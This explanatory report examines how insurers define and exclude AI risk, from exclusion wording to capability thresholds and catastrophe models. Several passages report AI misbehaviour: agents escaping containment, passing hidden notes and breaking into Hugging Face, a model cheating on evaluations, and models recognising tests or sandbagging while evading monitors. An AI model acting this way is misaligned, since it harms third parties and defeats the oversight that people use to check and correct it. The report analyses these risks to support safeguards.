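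When regulators rejected a form, they objected on the buyer's behalf to overly broad wording, missing definitions, conflicts with state AI laws, or the removal of the insurer's duty to defend its customer in court. A regulator who approves an exclusion decides only that an insurer may use the wording, not whether the excluded activity is dangerous.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit. This is the best sign in the filings that insurers worry about large losses in particular. But these exclusions mostly follow ISO's definition, so they remove cover for low-risk businesses such as bakeries as well as for laboratories.

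### "For", "arising out of" and "in any way involving"

The words that connect the AI to the loss can matter more than the definition of AI. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer that a ladder can hold 150 kilograms, when its limit is 100. The customer weighs 130, the ladder collapses, and he breaks his leg and sues the shop.

Hunton points out that some exclusions remove only claims "for" a stated kind of harm. If the insurer had excluded claims "for AI-generated output", the shop could argue that this claim is for a broken leg, and the insurer would probably have to pay. ISO's forms instead use "arising out of", which American courts generally read as requiring only some causal connection, a looser one than the customer must prove to win his lawsuit. The false statement led him to climb the ladder, so under CG 40 47 the insurer could probably refuse to pay. Under CG 40 48 it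 would still have to pay, because a broken leg is not an advertising injury.

A third group of exclusions removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" generative AI. The law firm Haynes Boone warns that AI is so widely used that it will often have played some part in the events leading to a claim. The table shows how the wording might affect three versions of the accident.

| What the AI did | "For AI-generated output" | "Arising out of" AI | "In any way involving" AI |
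|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot told the customer the wrong limit | Insurer probably pays | Insurer can probably refuse | Insurer can refuse |
| An employee copied the wrong limit from a chatbot onto the label | Insurer probably pays | Insurer can probably refuse, but the shop may blame the employee | Insurer can refuse |
| The chatbot only booked the delivery, and the ladder had a bad weld | Insurer pays | Insurer probably pays | Insurer can probably refuse |

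These are predictions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet indicates how courts will read the AI exclusions.

The customer is hurt equally badly in each row, and the AI is equally harmless or harmful in each column, so only the policy wording differs. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage gives a similar example from construction, in which a builder who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on a job done almost entirely by hand. The builder may also break a contract unknowingly because, according to Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, most construction contracts are written for traditional liability cover and don't allow for AI exclusions.

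A broad causal phrase also fits badly with how liability insurance usually works. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover normally depends on the legal nature of the claim. A hiring tool can lead to an employment claim if it discriminates and a privacy claim if it leaks personal data. The AI exclusions depend instead on the technology involved, so several of a customer's policies may each exclude a different part of one incident. The wording of a lawsuit then becomes important. The injured man's lawyer might allege a defective ladder without mentioning the chatbot, hoping that the shop's insurer would pay.

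An insurer that excludes only claims "for" AI output may still pay for losses it wanted to avoid. An exclusion based on danger would need a causal phrase between the narrowest and broadest wording, and the phrase would have to link the loss to the AI's dangerous feature rather than to AI in general.

### Accidents that somebody, or something, chose

General liability insurers pay for harm from an "occurrence", which standard policies define as an accident. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* observes that an AI agent may itself carry out a bad course of action that older software would only have recommended. Another National Law Review article warns that insurers may dispute whether harm from an AI system is an accident.

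Suppose an AI agent runs a cold store and has orders to cut electricity costs. It overrides a temperature limit that it has no permission to change, and a customer's vaccines spoil. The agent chose this action from several options and may have recorded its reasons. An insurer could argue that nothing about this was accidental.

The argument is weak under the usual wording. Standard policies exclude harm "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", and the insured is the storage company, not the agent. A court therefore need not decide whether software can intend anything. In a similar case from 2018, the Supreme Court of California held that a building firm's careless hiring and supervision of an employee could count as an occurrence, even though the employee was accused of deliberately abusing a student. Carelessly installing an agent seems to deserve the same treatment.

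The insurer has a stronger case if the company ordered the harmful kind of action and was mistaken only about the circumstances. In 2009 the same court ruled that a man who hit someone because he unreasonably believed he was defending himself had not caused an accident, since he meant to hit the person. Similarly, a company that tells an agent to break into a test system intends a break-in, even if the system turns out to be real. The company could reply that it never chose that victim. A court could accept either argument, and judges in other states may define an accident differently.

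The insurer could also argue that the storage company expected the loss if the company had watched its agent override the limit twice and left it running. This problem is more serious for developers because they publish what their models do in tests. Hunton quotes Anthropic's disclosure to investors that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". Knowing that a model can do this is not the same as expecting a particular harm, and courts usually require something closer to certainty. Still, an insurer that used such disclosures to refuse claims would give developers a reason to disclose less. A danger-based clause could prevent this by stating that a published warning does not by itself prove that the developer expected the loss.

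### Nuclear material, war and state-backed cyberattacks

The nuclear exclusion has probably been insurers' most successful attempt to mark off a class of loss they could not bear. The standard American endorsement for liability policies excludes harm caused by the "hazardous properties" of nuclear material, chiefly when the material comes from a nuclear facility that the policyholder runs or supplies. It defines the materials using the Atomic Energy Act, and defines some facilities by quantity. Equipment for processing plutonium or enriched uranium counts as a nuclear facility if the premises hold more than 25 grams of plutonium or uranium-233, or more than 250 grams of uranium-235.

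An insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies. For nuclear material this is fairly easy, since an inspector can weigh the plutonium and the operator has a licence. The nuclear exclusion also does not apply to ordinary uses of radioactive material. A hospital that treats patients with radioactive isotopes away from a nuclear facility generally keeps its liability cover.

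The nuclear definition has had few severe tests, because accidents are rare and the Price-Anderson scheme pays the victims. Its main failure for present purposes is that it takes no account of conduct, so it treats the best-run reactor in the country the same as the worst. It works because either reactor could cause a loss that ordinary insurers cannot bear, and because people can identify a reactor before anything goes wrong. An AI model has no equivalent of the 250-gram threshold, unless a test of its abilities can provide one.

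The war exclusion failed in the most important case on computer attacks. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the American drug maker Merck, which lost about $1.4 billion. Merck claimed on property policies that covered damage to computer systems. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents, and the United States and the United Kingdom had publicly blamed the Russian military.

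The insurers had to prove that the exclusion applied, and two New Jersey courts ruled that they had not. The appeals court held in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a civilian company that sold accounting software to civilian customers, whoever was behind it. The trial judge had noted that insurers knew about state cyberattacks and had not changed the wording. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

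The definition in Merck's policies required a government actor and a warlike action, and the attack met only the first requirement. If the wording had included cyberattacks, the insurers would still have had to connect the malware to the Russian government. An exclusion for "catastrophic AI events" could fail in a similar way if its drafters pictured a model taking over a power grid and the actual loss came from thousands of agents making bad trades.

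Lloyd's of London responded to the weakness in 2022 by telling its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. They had to exclude losses from attacks that significantly impaired a state's security or its ability to function. They also had to set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state, and whether the exclusion applied to computers outside the affected country.

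This definition depends on the actor and the severity, both of which are hard to establish. Model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in that market, leave the burden of proof on the insurer. One set allows the parties to use any reasonable evidence of who was responsible, including a government's official statement, while another omits this provision. Britain and the United States took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, and a company with 40,000 disabled computers can't wait that long for an insurance payment.

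Under the severity test, two companies with identical damage could also be treated differently. NotPetya badly disrupted banks and public services in Ukraine, but the United States kept functioning. Merck's American losses might therefore be covered only if its policy made an exception for computers outside the impaired state. Companies would not know whether they were covered until investigators had assessed the harm to a whole country.

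Insurers are still revising their war exclusions. Those filed in 2026 apply "regardless of the means used, including cyber means", according to Big I. This wording addresses the problem that lost Merck's insurers their case, but Insuraviews analysts point out that states usually attack through proxies who don't belong to an army. An AI agent that nobody ordered to attack would be even harder to fit into a definition based on government action.

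### Durable definitions and the terms of affirmative cover

Trout and colleagues treat these disputes as a warning. They note that policies still define a "cyber event" in different ways, and want industry bodies to issue model wording for AI before courts have to sort out the differences. They consider ISO's definition workable for excluding AI risk in general, but object that it doesn't distinguish a system that returns a paragraph and then waits from an agent that makes plans and acts on them for hours. A policy that explicitly covers AI may need to treat the two separately.

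A definition based on function should last longer than a list of products. Some insurers' forms mention large language models, image generators and autonomous agents, and such a list will become outdated when developers build something else. A definition such as "a system that takes actions without a person approving each one" would still apply. But functional wording can become outdated too. Hunton found one affirmative policy that defines AI as a system using "human-defined objectives". An agent that set its own goal might fall outside that definition, leaving the policyholder without cover in the case it feared.

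Under the blueprint, insurers would also decide in advance which losses count as a single event. Policies limit the payout for each event, and courts have argued at length about what an event is. Billions of dollars in payouts depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

Suppose the hardware shop's chatbot gives the same false limit to 400 customers, each of whom suffers $50,000 of harm. The shop pays the first $10,000 of each event, and the insurer pays the rest, up to $1 million per event and $10 million a year. If the policy counts the falls as one event, the insurer pays $1 million. If it counts them as 400 events, the insurer owes $40,000 for each, or $16 million, and pays the yearly maximum of $10 million. If the shop's share were $50,000 per event, the insurer would pay nothing when the falls count as 400 events. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies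 state directly what makes several losses a single loss, for example whether similar false outputs from one bad dataset count as one. They leave open how to treat harm that emerges when many companies' agents react to one another.

Affirmative policies already define their terms more carefully than the exclusions do. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to sell one to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. According to Hunton, cover depends on a defined "AI Incident", which includes an AI system exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval. Under this wording, the owner of the cold store could point out that its agent lacked permission, and should have less need to argue about whether the event was an accident.

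According to Big I, Testudo's policy covers injuries to people who rely on AI output, so it could pay for the broken leg. But Testudo does not insure companies that develop generative AI or adapt foundation models.

Other policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This is a promising way to separate uses because the insurer of a hospital's scheduling model does not have to decide what else the model could do. Insuraviews analysts expect exclusions to move in the same direction, with some insurers restoring cover for AI use that customers disclose and auditors can check.

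One practical difficulty with the arrangement is that suppliers update their models often, so the version a hospital declared may no longer exist. A more serious one is that an agent that escapes its controls has, almost by definition, left its declared purpose. If the insurer reads the clause strictly, cover ends when the agent goes wrong. A better clause would base cover on the purpose the policyholder gave the agent, and would keep the cover in force if the agent departed from that purpose.

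Some affirmative policies exclude "black-box" systems, meaning those the policyholder cannot explain. Hunton compares this exclusion with Anthropic's admission that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Read literally, the exclusion might remove coverage for every frontier model, including one used only to sort invoices. How well people understand a system has some bearing on how dangerous it is, but the clause would exclude far more than the dangerous cases.

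### A danger-based exclusion in outline

To separate dangerous AI activity from the rest, an exclusion would have to name the danger, connect it to the loss, and state conditions a court could check. In outline, it might read as follows.

1. **Activity.** The insurer does not pay for losses from training or running a model that has shown a listed ability in a named test, if the policyholder lacked a listed safeguard. One entry might pair the ability to exploit unknown software flaws unaided with isolation from the internet.
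2. **Date.** The version of the test in force when the policy began applies until renewal. A new result during the year obliges the policyholder to tell the insurer, and gives it a fixed period to add the safeguard.
3. **Cause.** The exclusion applies only if the listed ability was a direct cause of the loss. The presence of AI elsewhere in the chain of events is irrelevant.
4. **Ordinary users.** The exclusion does not apply to a business that used the model for a declared purpose and did not weaken its safeguards.
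5. **Proof.** The insurer must prove the ability, the missing safeguard and the causal link. If the policyholder failed to keep the logs that the policy requires, a court may presume the link.
6. **Unauthorised acts.** An act that nobody at the policyholder ordered or knew to be practically certain counts as an accident.
7. **Counting.** Losses from the same fault in the same version of a model count as one event.

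Item 1 borrows the best feature of the nuclear exclusion, which is that it relies on a fact people can establish before the loss. It replaces grams of plutonium with a capability threshold like those developers already use, and also takes into account conduct, which the nuclear clause ignores. Item 3 avoids the broad wording "in any way involving". Item 5 keeps the burden of proof where it was in Merck's case, but responds to a warning from Trout and colleagues that without proper logs, precise exclusions only move the uncertainty into the claims process.

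| Loss | Result under the outline |
|---|---|
| The hardware shop's chatbot misstates the ladder's limit | Insurer pays; no listed ability caused the fall |
| A hospital's scheduling model, which could also exploit software flaws, double-books surgery | Insurer pays; the ability played no part |
| A developer tests the same model with an open internet connection, and it breaks into another company | Insurer refuses; the ability caused the loss and the safeguard was missing |
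| The same break-in, but the developer had isolated the model and it escaped through an unknown flaw | Insurer pays, up to the policy limit |
| A developer trains a model that can design pathogens and never tests it | Insurer pays unless the clause also covers untested models |

Some insurers would object to the fourth row, because an escape from a careful laboratory can do as much damage as an escape from a careless one. They could limit the payment, or they could exclude models with the most dangerous abilities by removing the safeguard exception for them. Removing the exception would make the clause more like the nuclear clause, but it would also remove the incentive for laboratories to be careful.

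An exclusion that depends on test results gives a developer a reason not to test, or to choose a test that its model will pass. The insurer could remove the first incentive by excluding untested models too, but then a bakery's advert-writing software would need a test certificate to be covered, unless the clause specified which models are capable enough to require a test.

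## Whether dangerous capabilities can be specified before a loss

An exclusion based on danger needs a trigger that an insurer can establish before a loss. Insurers could base the trigger on the computing power used to train a model, the model's result on a test of a dangerous ability, the state of its safeguards, or an event such as an escape or a large loss.

| Trigger | Who can verify it | When they can know | How a developer could game it |
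|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, and the company that rents out the chips | Before training starts | Train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, or spend the computing power when the model runs |
| Capability test | The developer, and any outside evaluator it lets in | Once there is a trained version to test | Pick an easy test, train on its answers, or put off the result |
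| State of safeguards | The developer, and an auditor who can read its settings and logs | At any time | Switch safeguards on for the inspection, or list ones that do not work |
| Event or loss | Victims, investigators and courts | Afterwards | Conceal the event, or dispute its size and cause |

Training compute is the easiest to measure. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

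Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which the developer can calculate before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so this model would fall just below the threshold. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens would put it above the threshold but probably change its abilities very little.

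A more serious weakness is that the count excludes computing power used after training, when a developer can let the model reason for longer or run thousands of copies of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort contributed most to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Training compute is a sensible basis for deciding whose models need a test, but it is weak evidence of which models are dangerous.

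It is often easier to prove that an event has happened than that an AI system has a dangerous capability, but by then it is too late for an insurer to refuse to cover the activity that caused the event. Trout's Critical AI Occurrence and the harm thresholds in some statutes are triggers based on events.

### Developers' own thresholds

Frontier developers publish capability thresholds of their own, which an insurer could borrow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

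1. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
2. It can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical for a forthcoming model called Astra. It designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

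OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on these than Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

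This is strong evidence of ability, but lawyers would still have a lot to dispute in the definition. The first condition requires "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's account of the expert tests covers one browser and one operating system. A court can check a threshold of 250 grams of uranium by weighing the material, but it would need expert witnesses to decide what counts as "many" or "hardened".

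A contract would also have to specify either "has reached Critical" or "cannot rule out Critical", which were 25 days apart in Astra's case. The second is easier to prove because the insurer need only show that the developer lacks evidence of safety. It would also apply to every capable model that nobody has tested, which would close the gap in the outline exclusion that rewarded developers for not testing.

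In either version, the developer makes the finding. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, so it was willing to accept some setbacks because of its designation. If the same finding also cancelled its insurance, its staff would have another reason to postpone the finding until they had done more testing.

Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Both are harder to test for than cyber abilities. An evaluator can let a model attack a copy of a browser and see whether the attack works, but cannot responsibly let volunteers make a pathogen to see whether a model helped. Evaluators have to use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, then judge how far the results apply to real weapons. For CB-1, they can compare a model's answers with what specialists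 know about existing weapons. No such reference exists for a novel weapon, so an insurer that had to prove in court that a model had crossed CB-2 would probably face a dispute between experts.

### How far to trust a test result

The research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how many hours a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to half. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one software task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores attempts that involve cheating.

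| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An insurer that excluded any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would cover Sol under METR's usual method and exclude it under the other two. METR considers none of the figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the general trend and on test scores that OpenAI supplied.

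METR's usual scoring makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. An insurer worried about break-ins might prefer to give credit for cheating, because a model that can break into its own test has shown some of the ability the insurer fears. But the cheating rate is no more stable as a measure. METR believes it also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the task.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. An insurer would need its own contractual right to see test results, including those the developer does not want to publish.

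Models may also detect that they are being tested. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research tested Sol's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and found that 16% of samples mentioned that this might be a test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. For Astra, at high reasoning effort, the figure was 41.1%.

A simple model suggests how much this matters. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then:

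observed failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

A true failure rate of 1% would appear as about 0.59% if the model recognised 41.1% of tests, and an insurer could easily correct for that. If the model recognised 99%, the observed rate would be 0.01%. Apollo's figures include only recognition that the model stated, so they cannot rule out the second case. OpenAI researchers who study how models reason about grading and oversight warn that such reasoning may not stay visible as training continues.

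When testers tell Astra to do badly on a test, it can do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This does not show that Astra does so without being told to, but it means that a low score is weak evidence of low ability, whereas a high score is hard to fake unless the answers have leaked.

In tests of good behaviour, by contrast, a perfect score is the ambiguous one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems when their assigned task was too hard. Sol tried to do so in 56% of them, and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, or that Astra is better at recognising when it is being tested. A correction of 9 September to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. METR found it somewhat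 reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, and would worry more if later models appeared to behave much better.

Tests also change faster than policies. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests within three weeks of publishing Astra's results. The outline exclusion kept the same version of the test until renewal so that customers would know what was covered. But if a test's answers leak into training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, that version could stop measuring the ability before the policy expires. The insurer would do better to specify the ability and the pass mark in the policy and let an independent evaluator replace the questions.

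### Eightfold growth in a policy year

Most business insurance policies last a year. The blueprint estimates that the length of task an agent can finish doubles every four months, which would mean eightfold growth over the policy. If new models could finish tasks of up to 5 hours when the policy began, new models could finish tasks of up to about 40 hours when it ended. With a doubling time of six months, the growth would be only fourfold.

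This growth comes from new models. A finished model does not improve at this rate by itself, though better tools can make it more capable. A retailer that kept one version of a chatbot all year would hardly be affected, but a developer, whose business is training new models, might finish the year with one that the insurer never examined.

To stay below a limit between tests, an insurer would have to refuse models some way short of it:

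highest acceptable result = limit ÷ 2^(months between tests ÷ 4)

| Months between tests | Growth between tests | Highest acceptable result if the limit is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 5 hours |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| 1 | 1.2 times | 34 hours |

Time horizons measure the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Those tasks are mostly harmless, and dangerous abilities may grow at a different rate or arrive suddenly. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated one Critical in September. A year-long insurance policy that began in January would have been in force both times.

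### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic released one model as two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. An exclusion based only on the model's abilities would treat both products the same. OpenAI also limits Astra's advanced cyber abilities to approved users, and the ExploitBench results come from the version restricted to those users.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems in one cyber test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Most of the danger in that test therefore depended on the setup as well as the model.

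The customer's situation matters too. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose insuring a particular agent doing a particular task for a particular customer, with a log of everything it does. Their estimate of the claim an insurer should expect is:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

p is the probability of a claim, v is the share of the loss that can be traced to the agent from the logs, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the first part of the loss, which the customer pays), C is the limit, and E is the expected value. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a database, with v at 0.8, ρ at 0.1, a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit.

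| What the agent deletes | Loss | Expected claim |
|---|---|---|
| A test copy | $5,000 | $0 |
| A software firm's customer records | $500,000 | $3,528 |
| A payment company's ledger | $5 million | $7,200 |

Each row has the same model and the same mistake. In a simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues found that pricing by customer, task and log, instead of charging everyone one price, reduced the average error from about $17,700 to $569. Their own rules generated the losses they were predicting, so this checks the method's consistency but does not test it against real claims. They also used 1,000 real logs of coding agents to decide when a person should step in, which cut the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%.

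Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent cannot be insured by itself, but that a monitored role with limited permissions can be. This is persuasive for an agent that handles refunds. It is less helpful for frontier development, because a developer often runs a new model to find out what it can do, and a role limits the loss only if the agent stays within it.

### The Hugging Face attack

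In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside their role. The company had begun training several research models in May and June that it never meant to release. Some of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave notes for one another in a shared software service and, from 26 May, to reach the internet through it.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May. By 4 July the agents' activity had overloaded the service and caused an outage, and on 5 July staff opened a security incident. They fixed the known flaws and rebuilt the service, which erased the notes. The leaders responsible for the response did not realise that agents had been using the service to cooperate, and OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

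ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their new message board. Agents looked for answers elsewhere, and on 11 July they used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. Independent investigators at Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, OpenAI's security team connected it to OpenAI's own agents.

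| Trigger | What was true before 11 July | Would it have marked the test in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The main model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, if the limit was low enough to include Sol, but it would also have marked Sol's ordinary uses |
| Capability test at the High level | OpenAI had rated Sol as High | Yes for Sol; for the main model, only if OpenAI had already rated it |
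| Capability test at the Critical level | OpenAI had designated no model as Critical | No |
| State of safeguards | Protections against misuse were off, and monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running | Yes |
| Loss above a set sum | No large loss had occurred | No |
| Escape from containment | Agents had reached the internet in May | Yes, if the staff who saw it had told the insurer |

A capability test works badly as a trigger here because the attack happened during such a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how capable its models were, so a trigger based on the result would have taken effect after the agents had escaped.

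The state of the safeguards would have worked best as a criterion, because OpenAI chose it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. An auditor could have confirmed this from the settings on the first day. The company later estimated that the monitors it was running by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

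The insurer would still have missed the danger if its safeguard condition had covered only whether the agents were cut off from the internet. OpenAI could truthfully have answered that the agents had no direct access and that it had tested the barrier. It did not know about the flaws that let them through. The insurer would also have needed to ask about monitoring and any earlier containment failures.

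A condition that forbade tests with safeguards off would be too broad, because evaluators have to remove a model's refusals to find out what it could do for an attacker. A better condition would let the developer remove refusals only while the agents were isolated and somebody who could stop them was watching. Under the outline exclusion, the insurer could then have refused OpenAI's claim because the monitors were missing, without arguing over whether the isolation was adequate.

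### A conservative rule with frequent retesting

A defender of capability tests could reply that an insurer needs only a limit low enough to be safe and frequent tests to keep it current, not a precise measurement. The nuclear exclusion works this way. 249 grams of uranium falls below its limit, though nobody supposes that amount is harmless. Trout and colleagues already want insurers to encourage or require regular tests.

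METR has offered a form of assurance that would suit such a rule. It first judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks. Then, when evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it checked whether the model was an incremental improvement, with no important change in its design, training incentives or access to tools. An insurer could similarly keep a certificate valid for later versions that are incremental improvements, and require a full test only after an important change.

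A conservative rule would exclude more or less depending on the error in the test as well as the growth between tests. The top of METR's interval for Sol was about 3.5 times its main estimate. An insurer that wanted to keep models below 40 hours and allowed for that much error could accept a measured result of at most 1.4 hours with yearly tests, 6.7 hours with quarterly tests and 9.5 hours with monthly tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, would fail the yearly rule and pass the other two. Sol, at 11.3 hours, would fail all three, although OpenAI sells it to the public.

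Refusing cover for Sol would be a mistake if the clause applied to everyone who used it. But the outline exclusion exempts ordinary users, so a low limit would mostly affect developers and customers who ask for weaker safeguards, who are the people the insurer wants to examine.

The harder problem is that retesting can itself be dangerous. To measure a new model's full abilities, a developer has to run it with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did in July. An insurer that required monthly cyber tests without specifying how to contain them would be requiring more of the kind of testing that led to the break-in.

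OpenAI has since adopted a rule that largely avoids the need for exact measurement. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires the company to monitor every training run and test that uses tools and involves a model at least as capable as Sol. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

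An insurer could copy this almost directly. It would name a reference model, require the safeguards for any model that might be as capable, and check the monitoring logs during the policy year. Deciding whether a new model is at least as capable as an old one is easier than measuring its time horizon in hours, and the safeguards would apply in doubtful cases. Sol would become outdated as a reference, but the rule would err on the side of safety because each new generation would bring more models under it.

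Such a rule would have flagged the July test before it began, if OpenAI had given the insurer access to its logs. It is much weaker against a model that gives one person instructions for making a pathogen, because there may be no break-in for a monitor to detect and the harm happens where the developer cannot see it. For that danger, the insurer would still depend on tests like those behind CB-1 and CB-2, and on the model's refusals holding against every user who tries to get around them.

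## Whether catastrophe models can price extreme AI losses

An insurer can use safeguards and test results to decide whom to refuse, but to set a price it also needs to know how often losses of each size will happen. For everyday losses, it counts past claims. Disasters are too rare for that, so insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate such events and estimate the loss from each.

### A hurricane model, step by step

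Firms such as Verisk and Moody's sell hurricane models to insurers. A typical model works in five steps.

1. The modellers build an event set, a list of thousands of simulated storms with a path, a wind speed and a yearly probability for each.
2. The insurer supplies its exposure, which is a list of the buildings it covers, where they stand, how they are built and what they are worth.
3. A vulnerability curve converts the wind speed at each building into the share of its value that the storm destroys.
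4. The model applies the financial terms of each policy, such as the part of the loss that the owner pays, to find what the insurer owes.
5. The model combines the results for all the storms into a curve of loss against yearly probability.

In this example, an insurer covers 10,000 similar houses on one stretch of coast, each worth $300,000. Each owner pays the first $6,000 of any damage. The example uses only three storms to show the arithmetic.

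| Storm | Yearly probability | Damage per house | Insurer pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 10 | $9,000 | $30 million |
| Strong | 1 in 50 | $36,000 | $300 million |
| Extreme | 1 in 250 | $126,000 | $1.2 billion |

With p for a storm's probability and L for the insurer's loss, the model produces two results:

average yearly loss = Σ pᵢLᵢ = $3 million + $6 million + $4.8 million = $13.8 million

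chance of a storm costing at least x = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), taken over every storm with Lᵢ ≥ x

Each year there is a 12.2% chance of a storm that costs at least $30 million, a 2.4% chance of one that costs at least $300 million, and a 0.4% chance of one that costs at least $1.2 billion. The insurer needs about $1,380 a year from each house to pay the average claims, and access to $1.2 billion to survive a 1-in-250-year loss.

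Modellers can check much of this against evidence. American hurricane records go back to 1851, and engineers inspect damaged houses after each storm.

### Hazards that adapt

Unlike hurricanes, terrorists and hackers look for weak targets. If one bank guards its network well, the attacker may try another, so the probability of an attack on each bank depends on how well the others guard theirs. Attackers also learn, so last year's attack frequencies can be misleading.

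The records are short, too. If a disaster has not happened in n years, the record is still reasonably consistent with a yearly probability as high as:

highest plausible probability = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A run of years without a $100 billion AI loss puts an upper limit on the yearly probability of one, taken here as the probability at which a run that long would still happen 5% of the time. Businesses have used AI agents for roughly three years without such a loss, which is consistent with any yearly probability up to 63%. A loss-free record of 25 years, the time since the attacks of 11 September 2001, would lower the limit to 11%, and one as long as the hurricane record would lower it to 1.7%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without such a loss.

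Terrorism modellers partly avoid the problem by estimating damage separately from likelihood. They know fairly well what a bomb of a given size does to an office block, and they rely on expert judgement for how often one will go off. For cyberattacks, modellers track which suppliers businesses share instead of where they are located, because customers of the same cloud company can fail together wherever they are. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) models three such events: a ransomware attack on an email provider, another on a computer operating system, and the sudden cancellation of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

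For AI, insurers lack good inputs for almost every step.

| Input | Hurricane | Cyberattack | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | Storms checked against long records | Outages and malware, some with precedents | No agreed list |
| Exposure | Addresses and building types | Cloud and software suppliers, partly mapped | Few insurers know which models a customer uses |
| Vulnerability | Damage curves from inspected buildings | Cost per hour of downtime | Depends on each agent's permissions and the customer's backups |
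| Financial terms | Mostly settled wording | Mostly settled, apart from war | Mostly silent cover, with untested exclusions |

The hazard can also change suddenly. Trout and colleagues point out that releasing one model, such as Mythos, can change the risk for everyone even if the model has no flaw, because it may give attackers a new ability.

### Six sources of correlated loss

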